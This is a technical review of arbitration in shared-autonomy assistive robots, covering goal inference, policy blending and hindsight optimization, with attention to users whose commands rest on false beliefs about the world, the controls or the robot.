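# Arbitrating control in shared autonomy when the user's commands rest on a wrong world model

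## Shared autonomy and commands that rest on a false belief

In shared autonomy, or shared control, a person and an automated system jointly control one machine. The machine is usually an assistive robot, such as a wheelchair-mounted arm that lets someone without the use of their hands drink from a cup, or a powered wheelchair that helps its driver through a doorway. Typical users have a spinal cord injury, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis or cerebral palsy. The person and the robot both act at every moment, so some rule has to determine what the motors do when the two conflict. Most such rules rest on the assumption that the person sees the situation correctly. But people are often mistaken, as when they reach for a mug that someone has moved or misjudge how far a wheelchair will roll, and the robot can't distinguish the resulting command from any other.

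### Few signals, many joints

Assistive arms have six or seven joints, and specifying the hand's position and orientation takes six numbers, but the devices that users can operate supply far fewer. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) compared three devices that people with spinal cord injuries commonly use on powered wheelchairs: a three-axis joystick, a head array (a set of switches worked with the head), and a sip-and-puff switch (a straw through which the user inhales or exhales). With a one-dimensional device like the sip-and-puff, the user can move the hand along or around only one axis at a time and has to step through six control modes to reach them all. Twenty people, eight of them with spinal cord injuries, tried the devices on tasks such as scooping cereal and unscrewing a jar. They tended to find a task harder the more often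 they had to switch modes (a correlation of 0.26 in the injured group and 0.49 in the uninjured group). One of the eight people with injuries could not use the joystick at all, and another could not use the head array.

The signals are noisy as well as few. In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) write that the sip-and-puff is often the only device available to people with severe impairments, and also one of the hardest to use. Their version distinguishes between hard and soft sips and hard and soft puffs, and the user relies on breath both to move the robot and to change its mode. Fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw can produce a signal that the user did not mean. People with quadriplegia still commonly rely on sip-and-puff systems and mouth-operated joysticks, according to *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control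 for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026).

*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a survey by Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), reports a trial in which 23 people steered a robotic arm with and without assistance. Assistance raised their success rate from 86 to 92.8 percent and shortened the task. Full autonomy would spare the user even more work, but in a study with 24 participants, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), more robot autonomy lowered people's sense of control, the feeling that the machine's movements are their own doing.

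### Reading a goal from commands

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, split assistance into two steps. The robot first predicts what the user wants, and then a rule called arbitration sets how much weight that prediction gets relative to the user's input. Arbitration can switch control between user and robot, or divide the work so that the user positions the robot's hand and the robot turns it. Very often it averages the two commands with a weight between zero and one. Maeda (2022), in *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, lists what researchers have used to set the weight: the robot's confidence in its prediction, the distance to the predicted goal, the force between person and robot, and records of earlier trials. If the robot's share is too small, the user is left with all the work, as Farhadi and colleagues note, and if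 it is too large, the user feels less in control.

Goal inference is the prediction half: estimating which goal the user has from the commands so far. Suppose a wheelchair faces several doorways and the driver pushes the stick roughly toward one of them. That doorway becomes more probable. Bayes' rule gives the amount. The new probability of a goal is proportional to its old probability, times the probability that a user with that goal would give this command in this situation:

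$$P(g \mid s, u) \;\propto\; P(u \mid s, g)\, P(g)$$

Here *g* is a goal, *s* is the situation and *u* is the command. The robot reapplies the rule at each new command, starting from its previous result.

To use it, the robot needs a model of how people with a given goal behave. The standard model is a noisily rational user, who is more likely to give a command the better it serves the goal. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) write the probability of a command as proportional to exp(*Q*/β), where *Q* is the command's value for the user's goal and β measures the noise. The user always gives the best command when β is near zero and gives random commands when β is very large. For reaching tasks, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) define the value in *Legible Shared Autonomy* as the distance gained toward the goal minus a penalty for effort, and they describe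 this kind of user model as widely used in shared autonomy.

Researchers usually place goal inference inside a model of step-by-step decisions. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward or cost for each step. Its solution is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state to maximize the expected total reward. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden. The decision maker gets observations that depend on the hidden part, keeps a probability for each possibility, and acts on those probabilities. In shared autonomy, the state consists of the positions of the robot and the objects, and the user's goal. The goal is hidden and the user's commands are the observations, although an MDP is enough if the goal is known.

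The robot computes how likely a command is in the situation *s* that its own sensors show, but the user chose the command for the situation as they believe it to be. When the two differ, the formula still returns a result, with no sign of the mismatch. Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, use separate notation for the two situations and do not assume that they match. They point out that an earlier POMDP scheme treats them as the same.

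### Four mistakes a command can carry

A user can be wrong about where things are. They may steer a robotic hand to where a mug stood before someone moved it, or reverse a wheelchair toward an obstacle they have not seen. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) gives several causes of such errors: people overestimate distances, watch the scene with a delay, or cannot keep track of several sensors at once. Their actions are then reasonable given what they believe, but the belief is false.

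The user can also be wrong about how the controls behave. For example, a driver may let go of the stick at a door frame, expecting the chair to stop immediately, and roll into the frame. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) calls the user's expectation of what each command will do the internal dynamics model. A command that looks poor in the real world may be close to the best one under that model. The paper cites a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. The usual user model treats errors as random, so it cannot represent this systematic bias.

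A user who sees the scene correctly and knows the controls may still misjudge an action's result. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) gives the example of a user who guides the robot arm toward the left bottle, where the grasp is unstable and the task fails.

Users can also be mistaken about the robot itself, including what it perceives or intends. Liu and colleagues describe a user who wants a tissue and keeps pushing the joystick even though the robot has already settled on the tissue, because a cup stands in the same direction and the arm's movement doesn't show which object the robot has chosen. They also describe the reverse case, in which the robot has picked the wrong object and the user notices only once the arm has gone well off course. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the fact that users normally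 can't see the robot's estimate of their goal.

A user who meant to give a soft puff and gave a hard one has made a slip but holds no false belief. Gopinath and colleagues model such slips by separating the physical action the user intends from the one the device measures. Their model also includes the user's own idea of which puff does what, and a user who has that mapping wrong is mistaken about how the controls behave. In their simulations, correcting slips helped less as the user's idea of the mapping became less reliable, so a remedy for slips doesn't carry over to false beliefs, even on the same device.

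An odd choice may also be deliberate. Someone may steer past two clean cups to one they know is cracked because they like that cup. One way to distinguish slips, false beliefs and informed preferences is by what would make the user withdraw the command. A user who has slipped withdraws it at once, without new information. A user with a false belief withdraws it on learning the relevant fact. A user with an informed preference hears the fact and gives the same command again. The robot cannot tell these cases apart from a single command, because the joystick signal can be identical in all three.

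### Command, goal and accepted outcome

In shared autonomy, the user's literal command, the goal behind it, and the outcome the user would accept on seeing it usually coincide, but they can differ when the user is mistaken. The robot observes only the command. With the moved mug, the command is "left", the goal is the mug, and the user would presumably be content to get the mug from wherever it now stands. With the unstable grasp, the bottle falls even if the robot infers the goal perfectly. The user would accept a bottle that stays in the hand, perhaps a different one.

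Milli and colleagues give a good argument for looking past the command. They prove, for a simplified repeated game, that a robot acting on its best estimate of the person's preferences does at least as well on average as one that follows every order literally, and does better if the person is not perfectly rational. The proof requires the robot's model of the person to be correct, and they treat the person's errors as random.

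Random errors in a user's commands tend to average out, so the robot can still infer the real goal, but errors from a false belief accumulate. A user who wants a mug and thinks it is still on the left will keep pushing left, even if a bowl now stands there. If each push is *r* times as likely from someone who wants the bowl as from someone who wants the mug, then after *n* pushes the odds on the bowl have grown by a factor of *r* to the power *n*. The robot becomes confident of the wrong goal, and an arbitration rule that gives it more control as its confidence rises will give it the most control when its guess is worst.

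Much current work addresses a different problem, the noise and low bandwidth of the user's signals. Farhadi and colleagues call this the primary challenge in inferring intent, and propose combining several kinds of signal and calibrating the system to each user. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) similarly proposes gaze as an input to arbitration. Gaze should help with slips and weak signals, but it is less clear that it helps with a false belief. A person who thinks the mug is still in its old place will look and push in the same direction, so gaze would only confirm the mistaken command. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) is more relevant to false beliefs, warning that assistance may be mistimed, too strong or at odds with the shared aim if the robot's model does not match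 how the person reasons.

A robot can also be built to look for the false belief directly. In *MindHelper* (2026), a household robot (a separate helper, with no shared controls) infers that a man has an outdated belief about where an apple is. It stays silent as long as the belief does no harm. Once the belief keeps him from finding the apple, the robot fetches the apple from the refrigerator. This assumes the robot knows where the apple is.

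The robot, rather than the user, may have the wrong world model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted arm whose record of the room can be wrong. The robot may register an appliance as open when it is closed, and so fail to offer the help the user asks for. To the robot, the command makes no sense in the recorded situation, just as it would if the user had the false belief. Giving too much weight to a robot with an outdated model can cause a collision. In a simulation by Maeda, the robot followed a path that an operator had demonstrated before an obstacle moved, while a simulated user reacted to the obstacle's new position and pushed the robot away from it. In one layout, the robot's path could have a weight of up to 0.6 without a collision, but in the other, any weight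 above 0.1 led to one.

The robot's model of the person may also be incomplete. Milli and colleagues find that a robot with no representation of something the person cares about overrides orders it should have followed, and can do worse than a robot that simply obeys. They recommend building robots that lean toward obedience for as long as such models remain unreliable.

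## Policy blending in a grasping study

A robot that tends to obey the user still needs a rule for how much to defer. Policy blending sets this with a single weight, α, in a formula that Dragan and Srinivasa proposed in 2012.

$$\text{next configuration} = (1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

Here *U* is the next arm configuration that the user commands, and *P* is the next configuration on the robot's path to the goal it predicts. The weight α can change from moment to moment. At α = 0 the arm does what the user commands, and at α = 1 the robot has full control. If the user's input would put the hand 4 cm to the left of a bottle and the robot has correctly predicted that the bottle is the goal, α = 0.5 leaves an error of 2 cm. The user can therefore be less precise and still get the bottle.

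The formula also covers many older schemes. A force field that pushes the hand away from obstacles amounts to a blend with a constant α. A robot that finishes the grasp by itself once the hand is close enough switches α from 0 to 1.

### Predicting the goal and trusting the prediction

To compute *P*, the robot picks the most likely goal and plans a movement to it. The simplest method, which Dragan and Srinivasa call amnesic prediction, uses only the latest input and picks the goal nearest to it. When someone reaches past a bottle for a box, this method wrongly predicts the bottle until the hand is closer to the box.

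The alternative is to use the whole trajectory so far, which requires a model of how people move toward a goal. Dragan and Srinivasa assign each trajectory ξ a cost *C* that depends on the goal *G*, and use the principle of maximum entropy (assume nothing about the user beyond a tendency toward low cost) to turn costs into probabilities:

$$P(\xi \mid G) \;\propto\; \exp(-C_G(\xi))$$

This is the noisily rational user again, applied to whole movements instead of single commands. Since the user is still on the way, the robot has to consider every way of completing the movement, which takes too much computation for an arm with many joints. With a quadratic cost, the calculation reduces to

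$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to U}) \;\propto\; P(G)\,\exp\!\big(-[\,C_G(\xi_{S\to U}) + C_G(\xi^*_{U\to G}) - C_G(\xi^*_{S\to G})\,]\big)$$

where *S* is the starting point and a star marks the cheapest path. The bracket is the cost of the detour: what the user has spent so far, plus the cheapest way to finish, minus the cheapest path from the start. A goal that would make the user's movement a long detour is probably not the goal.

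Suppose cost is path length in units of 10 cm, and the hand has travelled 30 cm. The bottle was 35 cm from the starting point and is now 20 cm from the hand, so going there now would mean a detour of 15 cm. The box was 58 cm from the starting point and is now 30 cm from the hand, so going there would mean a detour of 2 cm. If both were equally likely at first, the box is now exp(1.5 − 0.2) ≈ 3.7 times as likely as the bottle, even though the bottle is closer.

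On trajectories recorded from real users, the whole-trajectory predictor identified the right object for significantly more of the movement than the amnesic one, even with a crude cost function, the sum of squared velocities. That cost function favors short paths, though, and users moved in different ways. Some moved one joint at a time, for example, which can lead the predictor to choose the wrong object.

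The robot also needs a measure of how far to trust its prediction. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

Confidence *c* is zero while the hand is at least *D* away from the predicted goal, and it rises to 1 as the remaining distance *d* shrinks to nothing. The idea is that a predicted goal becomes more likely to be the right one as the user gets closer to it. Another option is to use the probability of the predicted goal. The weight α then depends on *c*. In timid assistance, α rises with confidence but levels off before the robot has full control. In aggressive assistance, the robot takes over as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

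Averaging can bring the arm to a standstill. If the user pushes left and the prediction points right at the same speed, α = 0.5 cancels the two. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the user can always escape by giving some other input, unless the robot's velocity *p* equals −*ku* for every possible user velocity *u*, with α set to exactly 1/(*k* + 1) each time so that the two always cancel. The arm would also stay stuck if the robot responded to every input by standing still at α = 1. Only an adversarial rule would do either. The theorem guarantees that the arm can move, but not that it goes where the user wants. With α = 1 and a wrong prediction, for example, the arm moves steadily to the wrong object until the user's input changes the prediction or lowers the confidence.

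### Eight students and two objects

Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight students to make a robot grasp an object from a table by moving their own arms, which a camera system tracked. There were always two objects, and the target was the farther one. In half of the tasks the experimenters told the robot the target, so its prediction was right. In the other half the robot used amnesic prediction and headed for the nearer object until the student's arm came closer to the real target. The target was within comfortable reach in easy tasks and at the limit of the tracking interface's reach in hard ones. After practising without assistance, every student did each of the four kinds of task with timid and with aggressive assistance.

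Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. They took 30.1 seconds longer when the prediction was wrong than when it was right. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and tasks with aggressive assistance took 19.4 seconds longer than those with timid assistance. These differences can't be added up, since that would give a negative time for an easy task with a right prediction and timid assistance. Much of the delay came from particular combinations of these factors. Aggressive assistance was much slower than timid assistance when the prediction was wrong. When the prediction was right, it was about as fast on easy tasks and faster for every student on hard ones.

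The overall disadvantage of aggressive assistance therefore depends on how often the robot is wrong, which the experimenters had fixed at 50 percent. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate from the same data that aggressive assistance is more efficient overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16 percent of cases. This threshold implies that a wrong takeover wastes about five times as much time as a right one saves. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from eight students, one interface and one kind of robot error, though samples of this size are common. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review of the field, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) found a median of 10 participants among studies with more than two.

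The students mostly preferred the faster mode (correlation 0.66). They favoured aggressive assistance on hard tasks when the robot's prediction was right, and timid assistance whenever it was wrong. When the task was easy and the prediction was right, they were split, and some chose the timid mode although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. A few didn't realize that they had lost control in the aggressive mode, because they were following the robot's movement with their own arm and it was doing what they had intended anyway.

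When the robot headed for the wrong object, the students quickly moved against it. Moving away from the predicted object lowered the robot's confidence, and it went back to following them. Dragan and Srinivasa regard this struggle as a safeguard, because it shows up early in the user's trajectory and a robot could be built to detect it. However, *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, their two-page report on the experiment, says that students who had seen the robot err no longer trusted the aggressive mode and could not tell from the robot's motion whether it was right. *Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) also points out that a robot that learns a user's habits from past movements would learn from distorted examples, because the recorded path would include the user's reaction to the robot's mistake.

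### When the user is the mistaken one

In this experiment, only the robot could be wrong about the target, because the experimenters told each student which object to grasp and both objects were in plain view. This matches Dragan and Srinivasa's assumption that the user fully understands the task and that the robot's model may be incomplete. Under that assumption, a struggle between the user and the robot is good evidence that the robot is wrong, and the robot should give way.

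If the user is the one with the false belief, the robot shouldn't give way. Suppose someone has moved a mug from 30 cm to the left of the hand to 30 cm to the right, and the user hasn't noticed. The mug is the only object on the table, the robot sees where it is, and *D* is 60 cm. Confidence starts at 0.5, above the takeover threshold of 0.4, so aggressive assistance begins by moving the arm right, toward the mug. The user thinks this is the wrong way and pulls left. After 6 cm of pulling, confidence has fallen to the threshold. By the time the user's hand reaches the mug's old position, confidence is zero and the robot gives no help. The user has overridden the robot by pulling against it, as the students did, but here the robot's prediction was correct.

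The outcome is worse if a bowl now stands where the mug used to be. Once the user has moved left, the bowl is the nearest object. After 15 cm, confidence in the bowl has reached 0.75, and aggressive assistance grasps it. The whole-trajectory predictor would switch to the bowl even sooner, because a straight path to the left is a direct route to the bowl. A better predictor gives earlier help to a user who sees the table correctly, but it would make the robot choose the wrong object earlier for this user.

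Blending works better when the user is wrong about how the controls behave. If a user underestimates the arm's momentum and keeps overshooting a bottle, the robot still predicts the right target, and averaging its command with the user's pulls the hand back toward the bottle. This resembles the study's hard tasks with a correct prediction, where aggressive assistance saved time. Blending doesn't correct the unstable grasp, because the user and the robot are already aiming for the same bottle.

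The 16 percent estimate doesn't apply to mistaken users. It comes from weighing the time lost when the robot is wrong against the time saved when it is right, among people who knew what they were reaching for. A mistaken user would probably struggle against a correct robot just as the students struggled against a wrong one, so a correct robot would also cause some delay and dislike. The experiment also measured time until a successful grasp, which doesn't capture the damage a mistaken command can do.

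*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), the journal version of the work, concludes that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in both itself and the user. The 2012 paper explains confidence in the user as how easy the task is for them, so it can be high even when the user is mistaken, since reaching for the mug's old position is easy. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) comes closer to handling mistaken users. It uses a separate weight for each state, on the principle that the user's actions should get low confidence where the user can't be trusted to decide correctly. To apply this principle to a false belief, either the designer has to know in advance in which states users will be mistaken, or the robot has to detect the mistake. Disagreement between the user and the robot isn't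 enough to detect it, because they disagree whichever one is wrong.

### Two safe commands with an unsafe average

Blending can also fail when neither the user nor the robot is mistaken. If a user steers left around a pillar and the robot plans to pass it on the right, both routes are safe, but their average runs into the pillar. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, raises this as a general objection to linear blending, which by then was the usual method in shared control and especially popular for wheelchairs. Changing the weights does not solve the problem. Roughly equal weights lead to the collision, a large weight on the robot overrides a good choice by the user, and a large weight on the user leaves them without assistance.

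The cause, in Trautman's analysis, is that blending keeps only one future for each side. The robot commits to its best route before it takes the user's wishes into account, and then has nothing to offer except that route. Trautman's alternative keeps a probability for many possible paths of the user (*h*), the robot (*r*) and the people or obstacles around them (*e*), and chooses the most probable combination:

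$$p(h, r, e \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \psi(h, r)\; p(h \mid \text{data})\; p(r, e \mid \text{data}), \qquad \psi(h, r) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(h-r)^2}{2\gamma}\right)$$

The factor ψ is large when the user's and the robot's paths are close together, and γ sets how much they may differ. Suppose one route passes one metre to the left of the pillar's centre and the other one metre to the right. The robot gives the right-hand route a probability of 0.6 and the left-hand one 0.4, and the user clearly wants to go left. With γ = 0.5, ψ is 1 for the left-hand route and about 0.018 for the right-hand one. The products are 0.4 and 0.011, so the robot goes left. It doesn't drive into the pillar, because it gives that path a probability near zero. If the user and the robot each have only one likely path, with a bell-shaped spread around it, the most probable combination is the weighted average of the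 two, so linear blending is a special case. Trautman proves that linear blending is in general not optimal once the user or the robot has several distinct options.

Trautman's second objection is statistical. Many systems infer the goal from the user's commands, plan a path to that goal, and then average the path with the same commands. The user's input therefore counts twice, once in the prediction and once in the blend, and so does any error in it that comes from a false belief.

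The probabilistic method handles one kind of mistaken user well. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a distracted operator who drives straight at a low obstacle that the robot's laser scanner has detected but the operator hasn't seen. Plain blending may let the robot hit the obstacle, while the probabilistic method steers around it because none of the robot's likely paths go through it. A collision guard, which ignores any unsafe command, is simpler, but it also blocks users who know more than the robot. In another of Trautman's examples, a robot has to reach a service elevator beyond a crowd waiting in a hallway for an elevator. The operator hears the crowd's elevator coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and drives straight ahead. The guard rejects the command and sends the robot to the edge of the hallway, where the moving crowd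 traps it. The probabilistic method has kept a path through the crowd as unlikely but possible, and the operator's command is enough to select it.

Trautman presents these as thought experiments. The method works in both because the robot's probabilities are correct, near zero in the obstacle case and low but usable in the crowd case. A robot with an outdated map could rule out a path that has since become clear. The method also fails in the moved-mug case, because reaching for an empty patch of table is safe and the path that agrees best with the user's command leads there.

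When researchers tested the idea, its advantage over blending was small. In *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues used a wheelchair simulator to compare a practical version of the probabilistic method with linear blending and with no assistance, using data from ten people without disabilities. Their linear blend gave the robot more weight near obstacles. With a sip-and-puff switch, drivers averaged 29 collisions without assistance, 9.4 with blending and 5.4 with the probabilistic method. With a head array, the averages were 8.6, 1.3 and 2.2, so blending did slightly better. Ezeh and colleagues conclude that the two methods performed similarly. The sip-and-puff result for blending had a standard deviation of 14 collisions, so a few bad drives may explain much of the gap.

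*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) treats the user's goal as the hidden part of a POMDP instead of committing to a single goal, and compares this approach with blending.

### Blending with learned policies

Blending is still widely used. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control from 2020 to 2024 and found that 32 blended the user's input with the robot's, making it the second most common approach after optimization. Dragan and Srinivasa's robot planned its path from a cost function, whereas recent systems often generate the robot's input with policies learned from examples.

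Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, train one policy per goal on human demonstrations. The robot compares the user's latest commands with what each policy would do, and the goals whose policies match become more probable. Confidence is the probability of the likeliest goal minus that of the runner-up, and it sets the weight in the usual formula. If the two likeliest goals are equally probable, confidence is zero. This is sensible because the robot's own command is an average over all the policies and would point somewhere between the two goals. But confidence measures only how clearly the commands favour one goal over the others. If a user wants the mug but pushes steadily toward its old position, where the bowl now stands, the bowl's probability might rise to 0.9 and the mug's fall to 0.05, giving the robot a confidence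 of 0.85 in the bowl.

Twelve people used the system to grasp items of stationery. Compared with no assistance, plain blending shortened the task but did not noticeably reduce how much the user's and the robot's commands differed in direction. When participants went back and forth between goals, the commands differed even more with blending than without. Chen and colleagues attribute this to users not knowing what the robot has inferred. They got better results by also varying the arm's resistance so that users could feel the direction of the robot's commands, and ten of the twelve participants preferred that version.

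In Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, the robot's half comes from a pretrained vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot acts alone as long as the user does nothing. Once the user moves the controls, one of three rules applies: the user takes over completely, the two commands count equally, or the weight depends on how far they agree. In the last case

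$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

where θ is the angle between the two commands. If they point the same way, the robot's weight is 0.998. At a right angle it is 0.5, and if they are opposed it is 0.002.

On a real arm, the model alone succeeded in 8.3 percent of trials and users alone in 34.5 percent. Combining the two raised success to 64.3 percent with equal weights, 67.2 percent with the agreement rule and 77.4 percent with complete takeover. In simulation, equal weights did no better than the user alone, probably because one task required the user to move against the model for a long time. With assistance, a man with quadriplegia who was highly experienced in controlling robots finished the tasks on the real arm 15.5 percent faster and succeeded just as often as without it, but he ranked plain teleoperation first.

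The robot was again more likely than the user to be wrong, as its 8.3 percent success rate shows, so it made sense to use a rule that gives the user more weight when the two disagree. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Trautman's problem remains, because with either the agreement rule or equal weights, the arm may hit an obstacle that the model would pass on the left and the user on the right. The agreement rule also has the same difficulty with false beliefs as the distance-based confidence of 2012. If the model reaches for the mug's current position and the user pushes the opposite way, toward its old one, the robot's weight falls to 0.002 and the arm goes to the empty spot.

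## Hindsight optimization and the users who liked it less

Policy blending gives little help until the robot has some confidence in a single goal, which on a crowded table may not happen until the hand has nearly reached the object. But if the user could want any of three objects and all three are ahead, the robot can start moving the arm forward before it has identified the right one. Javdani and colleagues built their 2015 scheme on this observation. Their robot keeps a probability for each goal and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all of them.

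In the underlying POMDP, the robot knows the arm's position and the user's goal comes from a fixed list, so the only uncertainty is which of those goals the user has.

### From commands to goal probabilities

Javdani and colleagues assume a noisily rational user with a cost that depends on the goal *g*, and they compute two quantities for each goal:

$$Q^{\approx}_g(x,u) = C_g(x,u) + V^{\approx}_g(x'), \qquad V^{\approx}_g(x) = -\log \int \exp\!\big(-Q^{\approx}_g(x,u)\big)\,du$$

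Here *x* is the arm's state, *u* is the command, *C* is the cost of one step, and *x′* is the state that the command would lead to without assistance. *Q* is the cost of giving this command now plus the cost of the rest of the task. *V*, the soft value function, replaces the ordinary minimum of *Q*, which would assume that the user always gives the best command. The probability of a command is

$$P(u \mid x, g) = \exp\!\big(V^{\approx}_g(x) - Q^{\approx}_g(x,u)\big)$$

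Suppose the only commands are left and right. For a user who wants the canteen on the left, *Q* is 2 for pushing left and 3 for pushing right. *V* is then about 1.69, and the user pushes left with probability 0.73 and right with probability 0.27. For a user who wants the cup on the right, the numbers are reversed. If both goals were equally likely at first, one push to the left makes the canteen 2.7 times as likely as the cup. Three pushes make it 20 times as likely, as long as the *Q* values stay the same. The robot applies Bayes' rule in this way after every command to update *b*(*g*), the probability of each goal.

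In Javdani and colleagues' method, only the user's commands count as evidence of the goal. The detour formula of Dragan and Srinivasa uses the hand's starting and current positions, which works if the user alone has moved it. But if an assisting robot carried the hand 10 cm toward the canteen while the user did nothing, those 10 cm would count as evidence that the user wanted the canteen. The canteen's probability would rise, the robot would head for it more strongly, and that movement would raise the probability further. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by multiplying only the probabilities of the commands, so the goal probabilities stay the same when the arm moves without a command from the user.

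A goal can have several targets, such as different grasps for picking up the same ball. The robot helps toward whichever target is easiest to reach, assuming the user would accept any of them. An unstable grasp would therefore count as a success if it were one of the targets.

### One action for several goals

The exact solution of this POMDP would take into account how each action affects what the robot learns later, and computing it is intractable. Hindsight optimization, also called QMDP, simplifies the problem by choosing actions as if the goal would become known at the next step. The robot can then work out the cost for each goal separately and add up the results:

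$$Q(b,a,u) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u)$$

*Q_g*(*x*, *a*, *u*) is the cost of taking action *a* now and then acting optimally for goal *g*. The robot looks for the action that makes the sum smallest. In the experiment, the cost of each step also included a penalty of (*a* − *D*(*u*))², where *D*(*u*) is the movement that the user's command would produce without assistance. This term discourages departures from the command and, because it is squared, penalizes large ones far more than small ones.

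With a linear approximation of the future cost, the best action has a simple form:

$$a = D(u) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g b(g)\,\nabla V_g(x)$$

where *V_g* is the cost of finishing the task for goal *g*. The arm makes the movement that the user commanded, plus a pull toward each goal in proportion to its probability. In the experiment, the pull toward an object had a constant strength at a distance and weakened close to the object.

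This form shows why the robot can help early. Suppose two objects stand 10 cm apart, 30 cm in front of the hand, and each has a probability of 0.5. The sideways pulls cancel, but the forward pulls add up to 99 percent of the full pull, which is what the robot would apply if it were certain of the goal. If the hand is directly between the two objects, no movement brings it closer to both, and at equal probabilities the robot adds nothing. At 0.8 and 0.2, it adds 60 percent of the full pull toward the more likely object. In this position, the scheme behaves like policy blending with a weight that rises with confidence.

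The calculation assumes that the goal is about to become known, so it assigns no value to information, and the robot never moves in order to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the user's constant commands provide information anyway and people would probably find it frustrating if the robot kept testing them. The argument is weaker when commands are scarce. In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, Gopinath and Argall (2020) had the robot choose the control mode in which the user's next movement would reveal the most about the goal. In a pilot study with eight people, this significantly reduced the number of button presses, and it helped more with more limited interfaces and more complex tasks. The method helps the robot infer which goal the user has, but it doesn't test whether the user knows where that goal is.

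The experiment also used a simplification that affects how the assistance feels. It computed *Q_g* as if the user would stop giving commands and the robot would finish the task alone. This made the computation easy and kept errors in the user model from distorting the estimate of future costs, but it also meant that the robot's plans didn't account for the user resisting.

### Ten people, two joysticks

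Javdani and colleagues compared their scheme with policy blending in a study of ten people who had experience in robotics but had not used the system before. A canteen, a block and a cup stood in front of a robot arm. The participants used one joystick to move the hand horizontally and another to change its height, and closed the hand with a button. After a training session, each person picked up each object once with each system. Half the participants used blending first.

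Both systems predicted the goal in the same way and differed only in how the robot used the prediction. The blending system used Dragan and Srinivasa's distance-based confidence measure and gave no help at the start of a movement, while the new system helped immediately. The experimenters called the systems "method1" and "method2", but participants could tell them apart as soon as a trial began.

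The new system was significantly faster (*p* = 0.006) and required significantly less user input (*p* = 0.021). The slower a grasp was with blending, the more time the new system tended to save. It was no less reliable, since each system had two failed grasps. Participants repeated the failed grasps.

Even so, participants felt less in control with the new system and tended to prefer blending. Their mean preference was 2.90 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new system). When asked how much they would like to use each system, they rated blending 4.90 out of 7 and the new system 4.10. Neither difference was statistically significant. The mean preference is about two standard errors below the neutral value of 4, so the study suggests a preference for blending but does not establish one. Still, a clear gain in speed was not enough to make participants prefer the faster system, whereas the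 students in the 2012 grasping study had mostly preferred the faster mode.

The participants noticed the gain. One said the system took practice but then made things a little faster, yet still disliked "feeling it has a mind of it's own". Another complained of unexpected and unplanned movements. A third disliked the system at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved, so some of the reluctance might fade with practice. Roboticists using two joysticks may also care less about saving input than someone who has to sip or puff for every command.

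In the recorded movements, one participant who preferred the new system gave only enough input to direct the robot to the right object. In all three trials, this person gave no commands in one direction of movement, because the robot was already moving that way toward all the objects. Participants who preferred blending often gave commands that opposed the assistance. Javdani and colleagues also calculated the assistance the robot would have given had it known the true goal, and one of these users sometimes opposed that as well. The robot's way of reaching the object differed from the user's, so even perfect prediction of the goal would not have ended the conflict. This user was still faster with the new system.

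The user and robot may therefore struggle because they disagree about the path, even when they agree on the goal and its location. This is a third possible cause, besides a wrong prediction by the robot and a mistaken user.

### A feeding task and a shared workspace

The 2018 journal version by Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, first released as the preprint *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), adds two studies to the grasping experiment. For grasping, it reports a significant difference in how much control participants felt they had (*p* = 0.007). For the second study, the researchers recruited 23 people to eat with the help of a robot arm. The new scheme again did better than blending on every objective measure. Participants again felt less in control with it, but this time they liked it more and ranked it higher, and the preference was significant.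 The researchers also tested full autonomy, and opinions of it varied widely.

The feeding study thus confirms that users feel less in control, but not that they prefer blending. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues describe eating as the more complex task, and a reasonable interpretation is that people accept less control in return for help with something difficult. The 2012 study is consistent with this, since students favored aggressive assistance on hard tasks when the robot's prediction was right. But grasping and feeding differed in more than difficulty, and we can't tell from two tasks which difference mattered.

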